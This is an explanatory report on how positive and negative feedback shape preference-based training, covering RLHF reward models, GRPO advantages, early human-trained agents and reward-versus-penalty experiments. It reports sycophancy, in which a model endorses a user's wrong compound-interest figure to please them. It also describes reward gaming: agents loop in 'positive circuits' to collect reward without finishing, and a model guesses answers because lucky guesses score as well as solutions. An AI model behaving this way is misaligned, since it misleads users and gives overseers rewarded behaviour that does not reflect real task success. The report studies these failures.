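# Calibrating positive and negative feedback in preference-based training

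## How judgements of answers become a training signal

Preference-based training is a family of methods that train AI models, mainly chatbots, on judgements about which of their answers are better. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which gained wide attention with the release of ChatGPT. Developers use these methods when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can pick the better of two. Any fault in the judgements passes into the model. Raters may approve of nearly everything, reject nearly everything, or favour answers that please them. The best-known result is that models flatter users, which led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025.

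Suppose a user asks a chatbot to check a paragraph for a personal-finance blog and mentions being proud of how clear it is. The user has written that £1,000 in an account that pays 5% a year will grow to £1,500 in ten years. The model drafts two answers. In answer A, it calls the paragraph clear, accurate and ready to publish, and suggests a livelier title. In answer B, it points out that interest compounds, so the balance will be about £1,629, and offers a corrected sentence. A rater reads both and picks A.

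### From a choice to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers score higher.

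The second step uses the rater's click as a preference label, which records only that the rater preferred answer A to answer B for this prompt. Some early projects let raters mark the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, with no midpoint for ties, but developers still reduced each mark to a plain choice before training the reward model. A rater who finds both answers bad has no way to record that opinion. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the alternative.

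The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is a logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give $P = 50\%$. Solving for the difference gives $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, so if 70% of raters prefer A, the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. If 90% prefer A, the gap is about 2.20.

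Training finds that gap by repeatedly adjusting the reward model to lower its loss. For each label the loss is $-\ln P(\text{chosen beats rejected})$, which is large when the reward model gave the rater's choice a low probability. If $p$ is the model's current probability that A wins, each label for A pushes the gap up in proportion to $1-p$, and each label for B pushes it down in proportion to $p$. With seven labels for A and three for B, the pushes balance when $7(1-p) = 3p$, which gives $p = 0.7$. Real datasets seldom have ten labels for one pair, so the reward model has to learn its scores from many different prompts, including others where raters compared a pleasing answer with a correcting one.

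### What comparisons leave out

If A scores 1.85 and B scores 1.00, the formula predicts a 70% preference for A. Adding the same constant to both scores, such as ten or minus five, leaves the prediction at 70% because the constant cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Raters compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant can also differ between prompts without changing any prediction.

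Comparisons alone therefore cannot establish whether both answers are good or both are bad, and collecting more of them would not help. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true reward up to an additive constant, but that unknown constant is what would be needed to tell whether both answers are good or bad. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that developers should test a reward model on unseen comparisons and on the behaviour it produces, and should not read its raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

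Many chat products collect a different kind of record, in which users judge a single answer on its own with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

### From a score to a changed model

The model that developers are training goes by the name of the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For a given prompt it is a probability distribution over possible answers: perhaps a 20% chance of something like A, a 30% chance of something like B, and the rest spread over other drafts. Training shifts those probabilities. The policy produces an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ roughly in proportion to

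$$(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes this answer more likely. The first factor, $r - b$, sets how far to move along that direction and whether to move forward or backward. Here $r$ is the answer's score and $b$ is the baseline, in the simplest case the average score of a batch of answers. The difference $r - b$ is called the answer's advantage. This report uses "positive feedback" for a positive advantage, which makes the answer more likely, and "negative feedback" for a negative advantage, which makes it less likely. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) also separates the two at the mean score of the group.

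Suppose the policy writes four drafts for the blogger: two flattering ones like A, which score 1.85 each, and two correcting ones like B, which score 1.00 each. The mean is 1.425, so each flattering draft has an advantage of +0.425 and each correcting draft an advantage of −0.425. The update therefore makes flattery more likely and correction less likely. If the reward model had scored all four drafts ten points higher, the advantages would be the same.

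If all four drafts score 1.85, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. The same happens if they all score −6. Even without a baseline, a constant reward has no effect when averaged over everything the policy might write. It pushes every answer up equally hard, and the pushes cancel because the probabilities must sum to one. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged but removes much of the noise in estimating it from only a few drafts.

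This loss of signal is common in practice. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. The experiments used mathematics problems and an automatic checker that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In 28–45% of training batches, the scores were uniform and the advantages collapsed to zero, even though the checker had marked every answer properly. The usual training curves did not show the collapse.

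GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the blogger's case the standard deviation is 0.425, so the advantages become +1 and −1. If the two kinds of draft differed by only 0.05 points, the advantages would still be very nearly +1 and −1, so a slight preference would affect training about as strongly as a firm one. Lambert discusses a proposal to drop the division for a related reason, which is that dividing gives extra weight to questions whose answers nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

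An algorithm can learn from groups in which every answer gets the same score if it compares scores with a fixed threshold instead of the group mean. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) describes a rule that counts every correct answer as +1 and every incorrect answer as −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. If all four answers in a group are wrong, training makes each of them less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones. A fixed threshold requires a score with a meaningful zero, such as one from a program that checks arithmetic. Bradley–Terry scores have no meaningful zero, because adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the preferences they predict.

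Developers can also use a reward model without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N answers to a prompt and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If one answer in five has the feature that the reward model scores highest, that feature appears 20% of the time with a single draw, 59% with the best of four and 97% with the best of sixteen. Raising N is a simple way to increase optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly training or selection pushes toward high-scoring answers. In reinforcement learning, the pressure depends on the length of training and on a penalty that most RLHF systems apply when the policy drifts too far from the model it started as.

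### Two errors of feedback

Feedback is calibrated when its sign and strength follow the quality of the answer. Calibration fails when poor answers get positive feedback or good ones get negative feedback. The blogger's rater made both errors with one click, because a comparison that raises the flattering draft must also lower the correcting one. "Poor" and "good" are relative here, since the baseline comes from the policy's own drafts. If all four are weak, the least weak still gets positive feedback, which is how the method is supposed to work. The sign is wrong when it contradicts the drafts' real order of quality.

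How much damage labelling errors do depends on whether they are random. If careful raters would prefer the better answer 90% of the time, but one label in five is flipped at random, the better answer wins $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of comparisons. The score gap shrinks from 2.20 to about 1.05, so the feedback is weaker but still favours the better answer. More labels will establish the correct order despite the noise.

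An error in one direction, by contrast, does not shrink as more labels are collected. Suppose that raters who attended only to substance would choose B, the correction, 70% of the time, a gap of 0.85 in its favour. If A's pleasant tone is worth 1.70 points to the actual raters, the net gap is 0.85 in favour of A, and A wins 70% of comparisons. Collecting ten times as many labels would make the estimate of this gap more precise, but it would still favour the wrong answer.

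The labels don't reveal this bias either. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses raters who partly fall back on habits, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers, when they do not examine an answer closely. Bradley–Terry scores can represent a set of preferences exactly unless the preferences form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A steady habit creates no such cycle, so the fitted reward absorbs it perfectly and ranks the worse answer higher whenever the habit favours that answer by more than the difference in merit that raters noticed. Testing on held-out comparisons gives little protection, because the same raters labelled those comparisons with the same habit. Finding the error requires outside information, such as an answer key, an expert or, in the blogger's case, a calculator.

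### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or sound judgement. A model may agree with a mistake, as in answer A. It may give a correct answer, then abandon it when the user asks "are you sure?" but gives no new argument. It may also validate a decision or self-image that it should have questioned, or praise work more than it deserves.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for sycophancy with three conditions, all of which must hold. First, the user gives a cue by expressing a belief, a preference or a picture of themselves. Second, the response shifts toward that cue. Third, the shift damages what the paper calls epistemic integrity, for instance by dropping a needed correction, leaving a doubtful premise unexamined or sounding surer than the evidence allows. Answer A meets all three, because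 the user stated a wrong figure with some pride and the model endorsed it instead of correcting it. Warmth and agreement are not sycophantic in themselves. A reply that complimented the prose and then corrected the sum would fail the third condition. Nor is it sycophantic for a model to change its mind because the user produced better evidence.

Under this definition, a response can be sycophantic without containing a false statement. If the model had ignored the figure and discussed only the title, it would have proceeded as though the sum were right, which Li and colleagues class as endorsing a premise. The drawback of the wider definition is that the third condition requires judgement. It is easy to apply to compound interest but much harder to apply to a poem or a quarrel with a sister, and so far the support for it is a pilot in which annotators classified 48 items. The first two conditions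 also exclude a model that overpraises every text, whoever wrote it and whatever they hoped to hear, because it is not responding to a cue. Its praise is still miscalibrated and will mislead a writer who relies on it.

Here, praise and criticism are what a model tells a person about their work, while positive and negative feedback are signals that change the model during training. Criticism can therefore receive positive feedback, as when a rater picks a critical answer over a flattering one. Generous raters do not by themselves produce a flattering model. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GRPO's advantages always sum to zero within a group, so a reward model that gave every draft the same top score would not change the policy. The model becomes more flattering only if flattering drafts score higher than the others.

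## People training simple agents with reward and punishment

In the 2000s and 2010s, several research groups had people use reward and punishment to train programs much simpler than today's chatbots. The programs steered a simulated robot through a maze, drove a toy car up a hill or played Tetris. Researchers call such a program an agent, meaning that it observes a situation, takes an action and observes what follows. The trainer watched the agent and typically pressed one key to reward an action and another to punish it. Unlike a preference label, which only ranks two answers, each signal marked a single action as positive or negative, so the researchers could count how often people approved. Most of the agents used the numerical feedback without subtracting a baseline.

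### TAMER

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) sets out a framework, Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, that much of the later work builds on. Because people react late, a TAMER agent spreads each signal over the actions of the last few moments. It uses these shares as labels to train a model that predicts the reward the trainer would give for any action in any situation. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted reward, without considering later rewards. In Tetris, the agents cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game, which Knox and Stone reported was about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

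The agent only compares actions available in the same situation, so a trainer who is slightly too generous with everything does little harm. If two moves deserve −0.5 and +0.1, and the trainer adds 0.6 to both, the agent still prefers the second. But its predictions start at zero, so early in training it rates the bad move, now at +0.1, above a good move it has never tried.

### How often trainers approve

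In these studies, most people training simple agents gave more reward than punishment. In a 2008 experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, 18 people trained an agent, and 69.8% of the signals they gave were positive. An agent that learns well deserves more approval as it improves, but even in the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst, 16 of the 18 gave more rewards than punishments. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2014), Knox and Stone compared this result with their own records of 27 people who taught Tetris and 19 who taught "mountain car", a task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts.

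*Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025) seems to misreport a result from the Tetris group. It states that 17% of participants in the Tetris task kept giving positive feedback despite terrible play, and cites Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), which does not contain that percentage. A note in the 2012 paper reports that eight Tetris trainers had agents that could not clear even ten lines a game, and that all eight still gave more positive than negative reward. Eight of the 27 Tetris trainers is 30%. Getting 17% requires dividing by all 46 trainers, including those who taught the car. Both percentages measure how many trainers had poorly performing agents, not how many gave mostly positive reward, since all 27 Tetris trainers did that.

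Those eight people may have produced a positive total without rewarding bad moves, if they rewarded the few sensible ones and let the rest pass. The pilot study by Eggers and colleagues is better controlled in one respect, because its 14 participants judged recordings of a robot arm, which fixed the quality of the work in advance. Each participant saw two successful attempts to move a toy and two clear failures for each of two robot faces. Positive signals still outnumbered negative ones, with an average ratio of 1.71 for a plain face and 2.65 for a cute one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

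### Positive circuits

Unlike TAMER agents, most reinforcement learning agents add up all the rewards they expect from now on, weighting a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps away keeps 37% of its value, and at $\gamma = 1$ it keeps all of it. Looking ahead should make training easier, since the trainer could reward the agent for reaching the goal and let it find the route itself.

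Now take a robot ten steps from its goal, with a trainer who gives it +0.2 a step on average whatever it does. Arrival ends the episode, and the rewards stop. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the two courses open to the robot are worth

$$\text{finish: } 0.2\,(1 + 0.99 + \dots + 0.99^9) \approx 1.9 \qquad \text{circle for ever: } \frac{0.2}{1 - 0.99} = 20$$

so the robot circles and never arrives. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. The trainer could outbid it with a bonus on arrival, but the bonus would have to exceed 19.8, or about twenty presses of a +1 key at one moment. At $\gamma = 1$ no finite bonus is enough. At $\gamma = 0.7$ the trainer needs less than half a key press. Nor does the trainer have to be indiscriminate for this to happen. Any loop that collects two rewards for each punishment has a positive total.

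Knox and Stone tested whether real trainers create such loops. They took predictors fitted to the signals of 19 mountain-car trainers and had new agents maximise the predicted reward at various discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 predictors led to the worst possible performance, with the car still short of the summit when time ran out. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them did. Every agent collected more predicted reward at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$, so the failures came from the objective rather than the learning algorithm. The researchers watched five of the failed agents, and all five were moving in loops.

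The 19 people had trained short-sighted agents, though, and might have behaved differently with a far-sighted one. In a second experiment, 42 people recruited online therefore trained a robot in a 30-cell maze while it learned with one of five discount factors. Success fell steadily as the factor rose. The difference between $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$ was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0006), even with only seven to ten people in each group. Trainers adapted to the discount factor. All of those with $\gamma = 0$ agents rewarded more than they punished, while most of those with $\gamma$ at 0.99 or above did the opposite, and one trainer in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key had any effect. But they didn't adapt enough to prevent positive circuits. The predictors of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one, including those of half the trainers who punished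 more than they rewarded.

One remedy is to ignore future rewards, as TAMER does, but then the trainer has to correct the agent step by step. Knox and Stone found a better one. They sent the agent back to the start when it reached the goal and had it treat the whole session as one unbroken task, so reaching the goal no longer cut off the rewards. A constant +0.2 a step then adds 20 to the value of every possible course of action, so it cancels out and only the differences in the trainer's signals matter. In the maze, performance became generally high at every discount factor below 1. The remedy worked less well when the agent mainly updated its estimates for places near its current position, as many algorithms for larger problems do. Knox and Stone again suspect that the positivity of the rewards was the cause.

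Eggers and colleagues tried to correct the signals directly. Their version of TAMER flips some positive signals to negative at random when a trainer seems too lenient. In a small simulated cave, it scored higher than plain TAMER when two-thirds of the signals were positive, although its score stayed below zero for all ten episodes. The method measures leniency by comparing the signals with the task's own reward, but a designer who has that reward can train the agent on it directly.

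If each step instead earns −0.2, the same calculation gives a total of −20 for wandering forever and −1.9 for reaching the goal in ten steps, so the agent hurries. This is what the designer wants if the goal is the only way to end the task, and programmers often include a reward of −1 per step for this purpose. But if there is also a pit three steps away, falling in ends the task with a total of only −0.6. The agent will then head for the pit unless the reward for arriving at the goal is at least 1.4 higher than the reward for falling in.

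### Policy shaping

The problem with circuits comes from treating a key press as reward to collect. *Policy Shaping* (2013), by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, treats it as evidence instead. Its method, Advise, takes "right" and "wrong" as fallible reports about whether an action was the best one. Two numbers describe the trainer: $L$, the probability that the trainer gives a signal, and $C$, the probability that a signal is correct.

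Suppose an action has had $p$ positive and $n$ negative signals. If the action is right, the probability of that record is proportional to $C^p(1-C)^n$. If it is wrong, the two factors change places and the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^p C^n$. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{action is right}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}, \qquad d = p - n$$

Only the difference between the counts matters. With $d = 3$ and $C = 0.8$, the probability is $0.512/0.520$, or 98%. With $C = 0.55$, only slightly better than chance, the same difference gives 65%. $L$ affects how fast signals accumulate, but it doesn't appear in the formula because a missing signal counts as no evidence. Advise then multiplies these probabilities by those the agent has learned from the task's own rewards, so experience can outweigh a bad trainer's feedback.

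Griffith and colleagues tested the method on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer whose $L$ and $C$ they could set. They compared it with an agent that learned from the game alone and with other ways of using the signals. One of these was reward shaping, which converts each signal into points and adds them to the game's reward. The table gives the gain over the unaided agent across 300 games, as a fraction of the highest possible total.

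| How often signals come | How often they are right | Pac-Man, Advise | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Frogger, Advise | Frogger, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 100% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 55% | −0.01 | −0.47 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

(The original table seems to swap the settings for rare and unreliable signals, and the surrounding discussion supports the order above.) Rare but accurate signals still helped. Constant signals that were right only 55% of the time barely harmed Advise, but in Pac-Man they made the agent trained with reward shaping perform far worse than the unaided agent. In *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) had one simulated cleaning robot advise another, and they also singled out consistent advice as especially important.

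The comparison somewhat favors Advise, because Advise had the true value of $C$, whereas Griffith and colleagues tuned the rival methods for perfect signals and left them at those settings. Real trainers also give far fewer signals. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used the same Pac-Man grid with people and set the default signal rate to 1% of steps to reduce the demand on trainers' attention.

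A more serious limitation is that the simulated trainer made its mistakes at random. If a trainer approves of everything, a wrong action tried three times gets three positive signals, and the formula with $C = 0.8$ gives it a 98% probability of being right. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues also assumed that each situation has only one right action, so approval of one action counts against the others. This helps if the agent has tried every action equally often, because the approvals then cancel. But if it has tried one wrong action three times and never tried the three alternatives, the wrong action still gets a 96% probability of being right.

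Modeling a generous trainer requires two accuracies, one for right actions and one for wrong ones. Suppose a trainer approves of 95% of right actions and 70% of wrong ones. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is right by $0.95/0.70$, or about 1.36, so three approvals raise the probability from 50% to 71%. A single punishment lowers it from 50% to 14%, so this trainer's rare punishments carry most of the information. If a trainer approves of everything, the multiplier is 1 and the probability stays at 50% after any number of approvals.

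### COACH and feedback that fades

TAMER and Advise both assume that a trainer judges an action the same way whenever it occurs. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people don't. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. After each step, the participant gave feedback on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (treats). The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, depending on the participant's group, the dog walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour.

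The first step of that third round was therefore identical for everyone, but participants rewarded it if it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. The average feedback was +9.8 from participants whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those who had already seen the detour, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage, which is an action's value minus the average value of what the agent currently does. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. When the agent nearly always takes the worst action, its average is about 0, so the middle action's advantage is about +5. When it nearly always takes the best action, its average is about 10, so the middle action's advantage is about −5. Feedback for the best action also shrinks as the agent takes it more often. If the agent takes the best action 90% of the time and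 the worst action otherwise, the best action's advantage is +1, and at 99% it is +0.1.

The fit is imperfect for a dog that had been taking the detour all along. The detour is average for that dog, so it should have scored about zero, but it scored −18.3. Perhaps participants were punishing the dog for failing to improve. Two of the study's three groups gave negative feedback on average, which complicates the claim that trainers are generous. Evidently, how positive people are depends on what they have just watched, and possibly on whether they must respond to every step.

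Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), uses the trainer's signal in place of the advantage $r - b$ in the policy update. The trainer judges each action against the agent's current skill, so the program doesn't have to estimate that comparison. If the signal equals the advantage, the agent converges to a policy that no small change would improve. In practice, the trainer can only guess the agent's current policy by watching it. A trainer who gives every action the same positive signal has no effect on average, as with any constant reward, though chance can still shift the policy over a short run. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds.

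### What silence means

Trainers give no feedback on many actions, and what their silence means depends on their habits. It means disapproval from a trainer who rewards every good action and ignores the rest, but approval from one who only punishes mistakes. A trainer may also stop rewarding a good action because the agent has clearly learned it, or give no feedback because they are tired.

Each algorithm assumes a meaning for the trainer's silence. Advise treats it as no evidence, and COACH makes no change in response to it, which suits a trainer who gives less feedback as the agent improves. In Knox and Stone's maze experiments, the predictor recorded each unrewarded action as a zero. This works well when the trainer rewards good steps and ignores bad ones, since zero is lower than the reward for a good step. It works badly when the trainer gradually stops rewarding good steps. If a well-learned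 action has a predicted reward of 1 and each silent step moves the prediction a fifth of the way to zero, the prediction falls to 0.26 after six silent steps. The agent then switches to a worse action whose earlier prediction of 0.3 has not changed. MacGlashan and colleagues report that in one case in their robot trials, a TAMER agent unlearned a behaviour because the rewards for it had tapered off.

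Another approach is to use signals that trainers give without meaning to. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews attempts to use the brain's electrical response to noticing an error. The response appears within about half a second, and the trainer doesn't have to press a key.

### What later methods kept

RLHF kept TAMER's learned predictor of human judgements, now called the reward model, but mostly replaced key presses for reward or punishment with choices between two answers. A rater who likes everything still has to rank one answer below the other, so the data no longer reflects how generous raters are in general.

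Feedback is also still measured relative to the learner's current skill, but the algorithm now subtracts the baseline, which trainers used to do in their heads. Human judgements still shift while a model learns. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) lists hands-on human training and RLHF among twelve families of methods in which the signal can change during training. It says that how fast the signal can change without disrupting learning is an open question.

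Positive circuits are unlikely in the usual training of chatbots, because the reward model scores a finished answer once and stalling earns nothing extra. They could reappear in long tasks if a developer rewarded an agent for each promising step and let it decide when to stop.

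## Language models trained on positive or negative feedback alone

People who train simple agents tend to reward more than they punish, which makes it hard to tell the effects of positive and negative feedback apart. Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check a model's final answer against the known one, so the feedback doesn't depend on how generous a trainer is. Developers call training on this kind of feedback reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) used RLVR to train language models on only positive or only negative feedback.

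### Rewards alone and penalties alone

In their setup a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, with no baseline. The expected score for a prompt $x$ splits into two parts:

$$\sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;=\; \sum_{y\ \text{right}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \sum_{y\ \text{wrong}} \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Zhu and colleagues distinguish positive sample reinforcement, which trains only on right answers and makes them more likely, from negative sample reinforcement, which trains only on wrong answers and makes them less likely.

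Zhu and colleagues mainly trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. In the runs that used only positive or only negative feedback, the researchers switched off the usual normalisation of scores because it would have reduced every score to zero.

They measured success with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is right. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it within 16 attempts, whereas a model that always repeats the same wrong answer gains nothing from retrying. A high score at large $k$ is therefore a sign of varied answers. The table gives pass@k as a percentage, and the last column shows a combined method that weights positive feedback at 0.1.

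| Test | Attempts | Before training | Rewards alone | Penalties alone | Both (GRPO) | Rewards at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| MATH | 16 | 91.6 | 86.2 | 92.4 | 90.6 | 92.4 |
| MATH | 256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 95.5 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 61.7 | 62.0 |
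| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

Training with rewards alone raised first-attempt success on all three tests, but the trained model did worse than the untrained one when both were given enough attempts. On MATH, it had fallen behind by the fourth attempt. Training with penalties alone gave nearly the same first-attempt success, and the model did not fall behind the untrained one when both were given more attempts.

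The paper's claim that penalties improve results up to 256 attempts is slightly overstated. At 256 attempts, penalties only matched the untrained model on MATH and AMC23. They did better on AIME 2025, scoring 53.3% against 46.7%, but that test has 30 problems, so the difference is two problems.

A second model, Qwen3-4B, has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested it with that mode off, to see whether training would bring out ability the model already had. After training with penalties alone, it solved 94.0% of MATH problems at the first attempt, close to the 94.5% it reached with the reasoning mode on. Training with rewards alone didn't improve it and made it clearly worse on MATH and AMC23.

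### What one update does to the next token

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhu and colleagues worked out how one update changes the logits. If the model drew token $s$ and the answer was right, the logit of $s$ rises in proportion to $\pi_s(1-\pi_s)$ and the logit of every other token $v$ falls in proportion to $\pi_v\pi_s$, where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_v$ are the probabilities of the two tokens. If the answer was wrong, the logit of $s$ falls and the others rise, in the same proportions.

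Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and assigns a probability of 60% to A, 30% to B and 10% to C. A leads to a wrong answer, and B and C lead to right ones.

| Draw and feedback | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, penalised | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |
| B, rewarded | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.03 |
| C, rewarded | −0.06 | −0.03 | +0.09 |

Penalising A raises the probability of both good alternatives, B and C, in proportion to their existing probabilities. After a full step of this size, the probabilities are about 50%, 38% and 11%. Rewarding B raises its probability and lowers C's, though C is just as good. Repeated many times, rewards like this concentrate probability on whichever right answers the model happened to produce first, which fits the loss of variety in the experiment.

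The bottom two rows must add up to the top row. The probabilities of right and wrong answers sum to one, so over all possible draws, making right answers more likely is the same as making wrong ones less likely. The two kinds of training differ because a model learns from only a few draws. In eight draws, C has a 43% chance of never appearing, in which case rewards for B keep lowering C's probability. Variety can shrink even without bad luck, since the penalty on A raised B's probability three times as much as C's. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse an idealised version of GRPO and find that the model ends up concentrated on the right answer that was most likely at the start.

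Penalties have two further properties that protect what a model already knows. If a wrong answer contains a token with a probability of 99%, perhaps one that is part of ordinary grammar, the factor $1-\pi_s$ makes the penalty on that token tiny. Penalties for a problem also stop once the model no longer gets it wrong, whereas rewards would keep sharpening the distribution.

This protection does not last, however. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they continued penalty-only training for hundreds of updates. Their combined method, Weighted-REINFORCE, keeps the penalties at full strength and multiplies the rewards by 0.1. It did not show this decline, and it had the best or joint-best score on MATH at every number of attempts up to 64.

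### Other models and open-ended answers

Both of Zhu and colleagues' models came from the Qwen family and were already strong at mathematics. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models and found that the outcome depended on the starting model. On a mathematics-specialised Qwen model, positive or negative feedback alone raised the training reward, but using both raised it more. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason at length from a larger model's examples, got worse with either kind of feedback alone.

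Trained with rewards alone, Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model, began to guess answers without working them out, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful solution. With penalties alone, its score fluctuated and it eventually produced garbled text. Each penalty moves probability from a likely token to other tokens, and without positive feedback to mark the good ones, some of that probability goes to irrelevant tokens.

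Tang and colleagues also found that the effect on variety depends on how likely the model already considered the token. Penalising a token that the model was confident about spreads probability out, but penalising an unlikely one concentrates it further. In the three-token example, if C were the wrong token, penalising it would change the logits of A, B and C by +0.06, +0.03 and −0.09, so A, already the most likely token, would gain the most. Rewarding an unlikely token widens the distribution.

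When the researchers varied the strength of positive and negative feedback on the mathematics model, a positive-to-negative ratio of 0.5 gave the best results on held-out problems. They tried no ratio below 0.2, so the 0.1 that Zhu and colleagues used could still do as well or better.

*EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, May 2026) tested positive and negative feedback separately on open-ended medical answers, which no program can mark simply right or wrong. Each answer was scored on its format, its similarity to a reference answer and another language model's judgment, and answers scoring at or above their group's average were treated as positive. The paper concludes that training on either kind of feedback alone harms performance. Results on one test set support this, with an average score of 0.677 for both kinds together, 0.657 for positive feedback alone and 0.667 for negative feedback alone.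 But on the other test set, positive feedback alone tied with both kinds together at 0.539, while negative feedback alone scored 0.510.

The trade-off was larger on the second test set than in these averages. Compared with training on both signs, training on rewards alone raised the judge model's score from 0.649 to 0.783 but lowered word overlap with the reference answers from 0.186 to 0.147. Training on penalties alone lowered the judge score to 0.544 and raised the overlap to 0.194. Which one looks better depends on how much the judge can be trusted, and the training reward itself included a judge model's verdict.

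Zeng and colleagues got the best results when negative feedback had five times the weight of positive feedback, a positive-to-negative ratio of 0.2. Overlap with the reference answers was 0.337 at that ratio, 0.322 at 0.1, 0.263 at 0.05 and 0.327 with no positive feedback. This uneven pattern could partly reflect chance differences between runs, so the optimum may be less exact than it sounds. Still, all three research groups got good results by making positive feedback weaker than negative.

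On hard problems, a model may produce only wrong answers, leaving only negative feedback to train on. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained a Llama model using groups of 16 answers per problem. Nearly 45% of the groups contained no right answer early in training, and about 35% still had none at the end. These groups provide no training signal in GRPO because all their answers get the same score. Their method penalizes wrong answers more heavily when the model is more confident in them, so scores differ even within an all-wrong group. It beat ordinary GRPO on two models, with most of the gain on harder problems.

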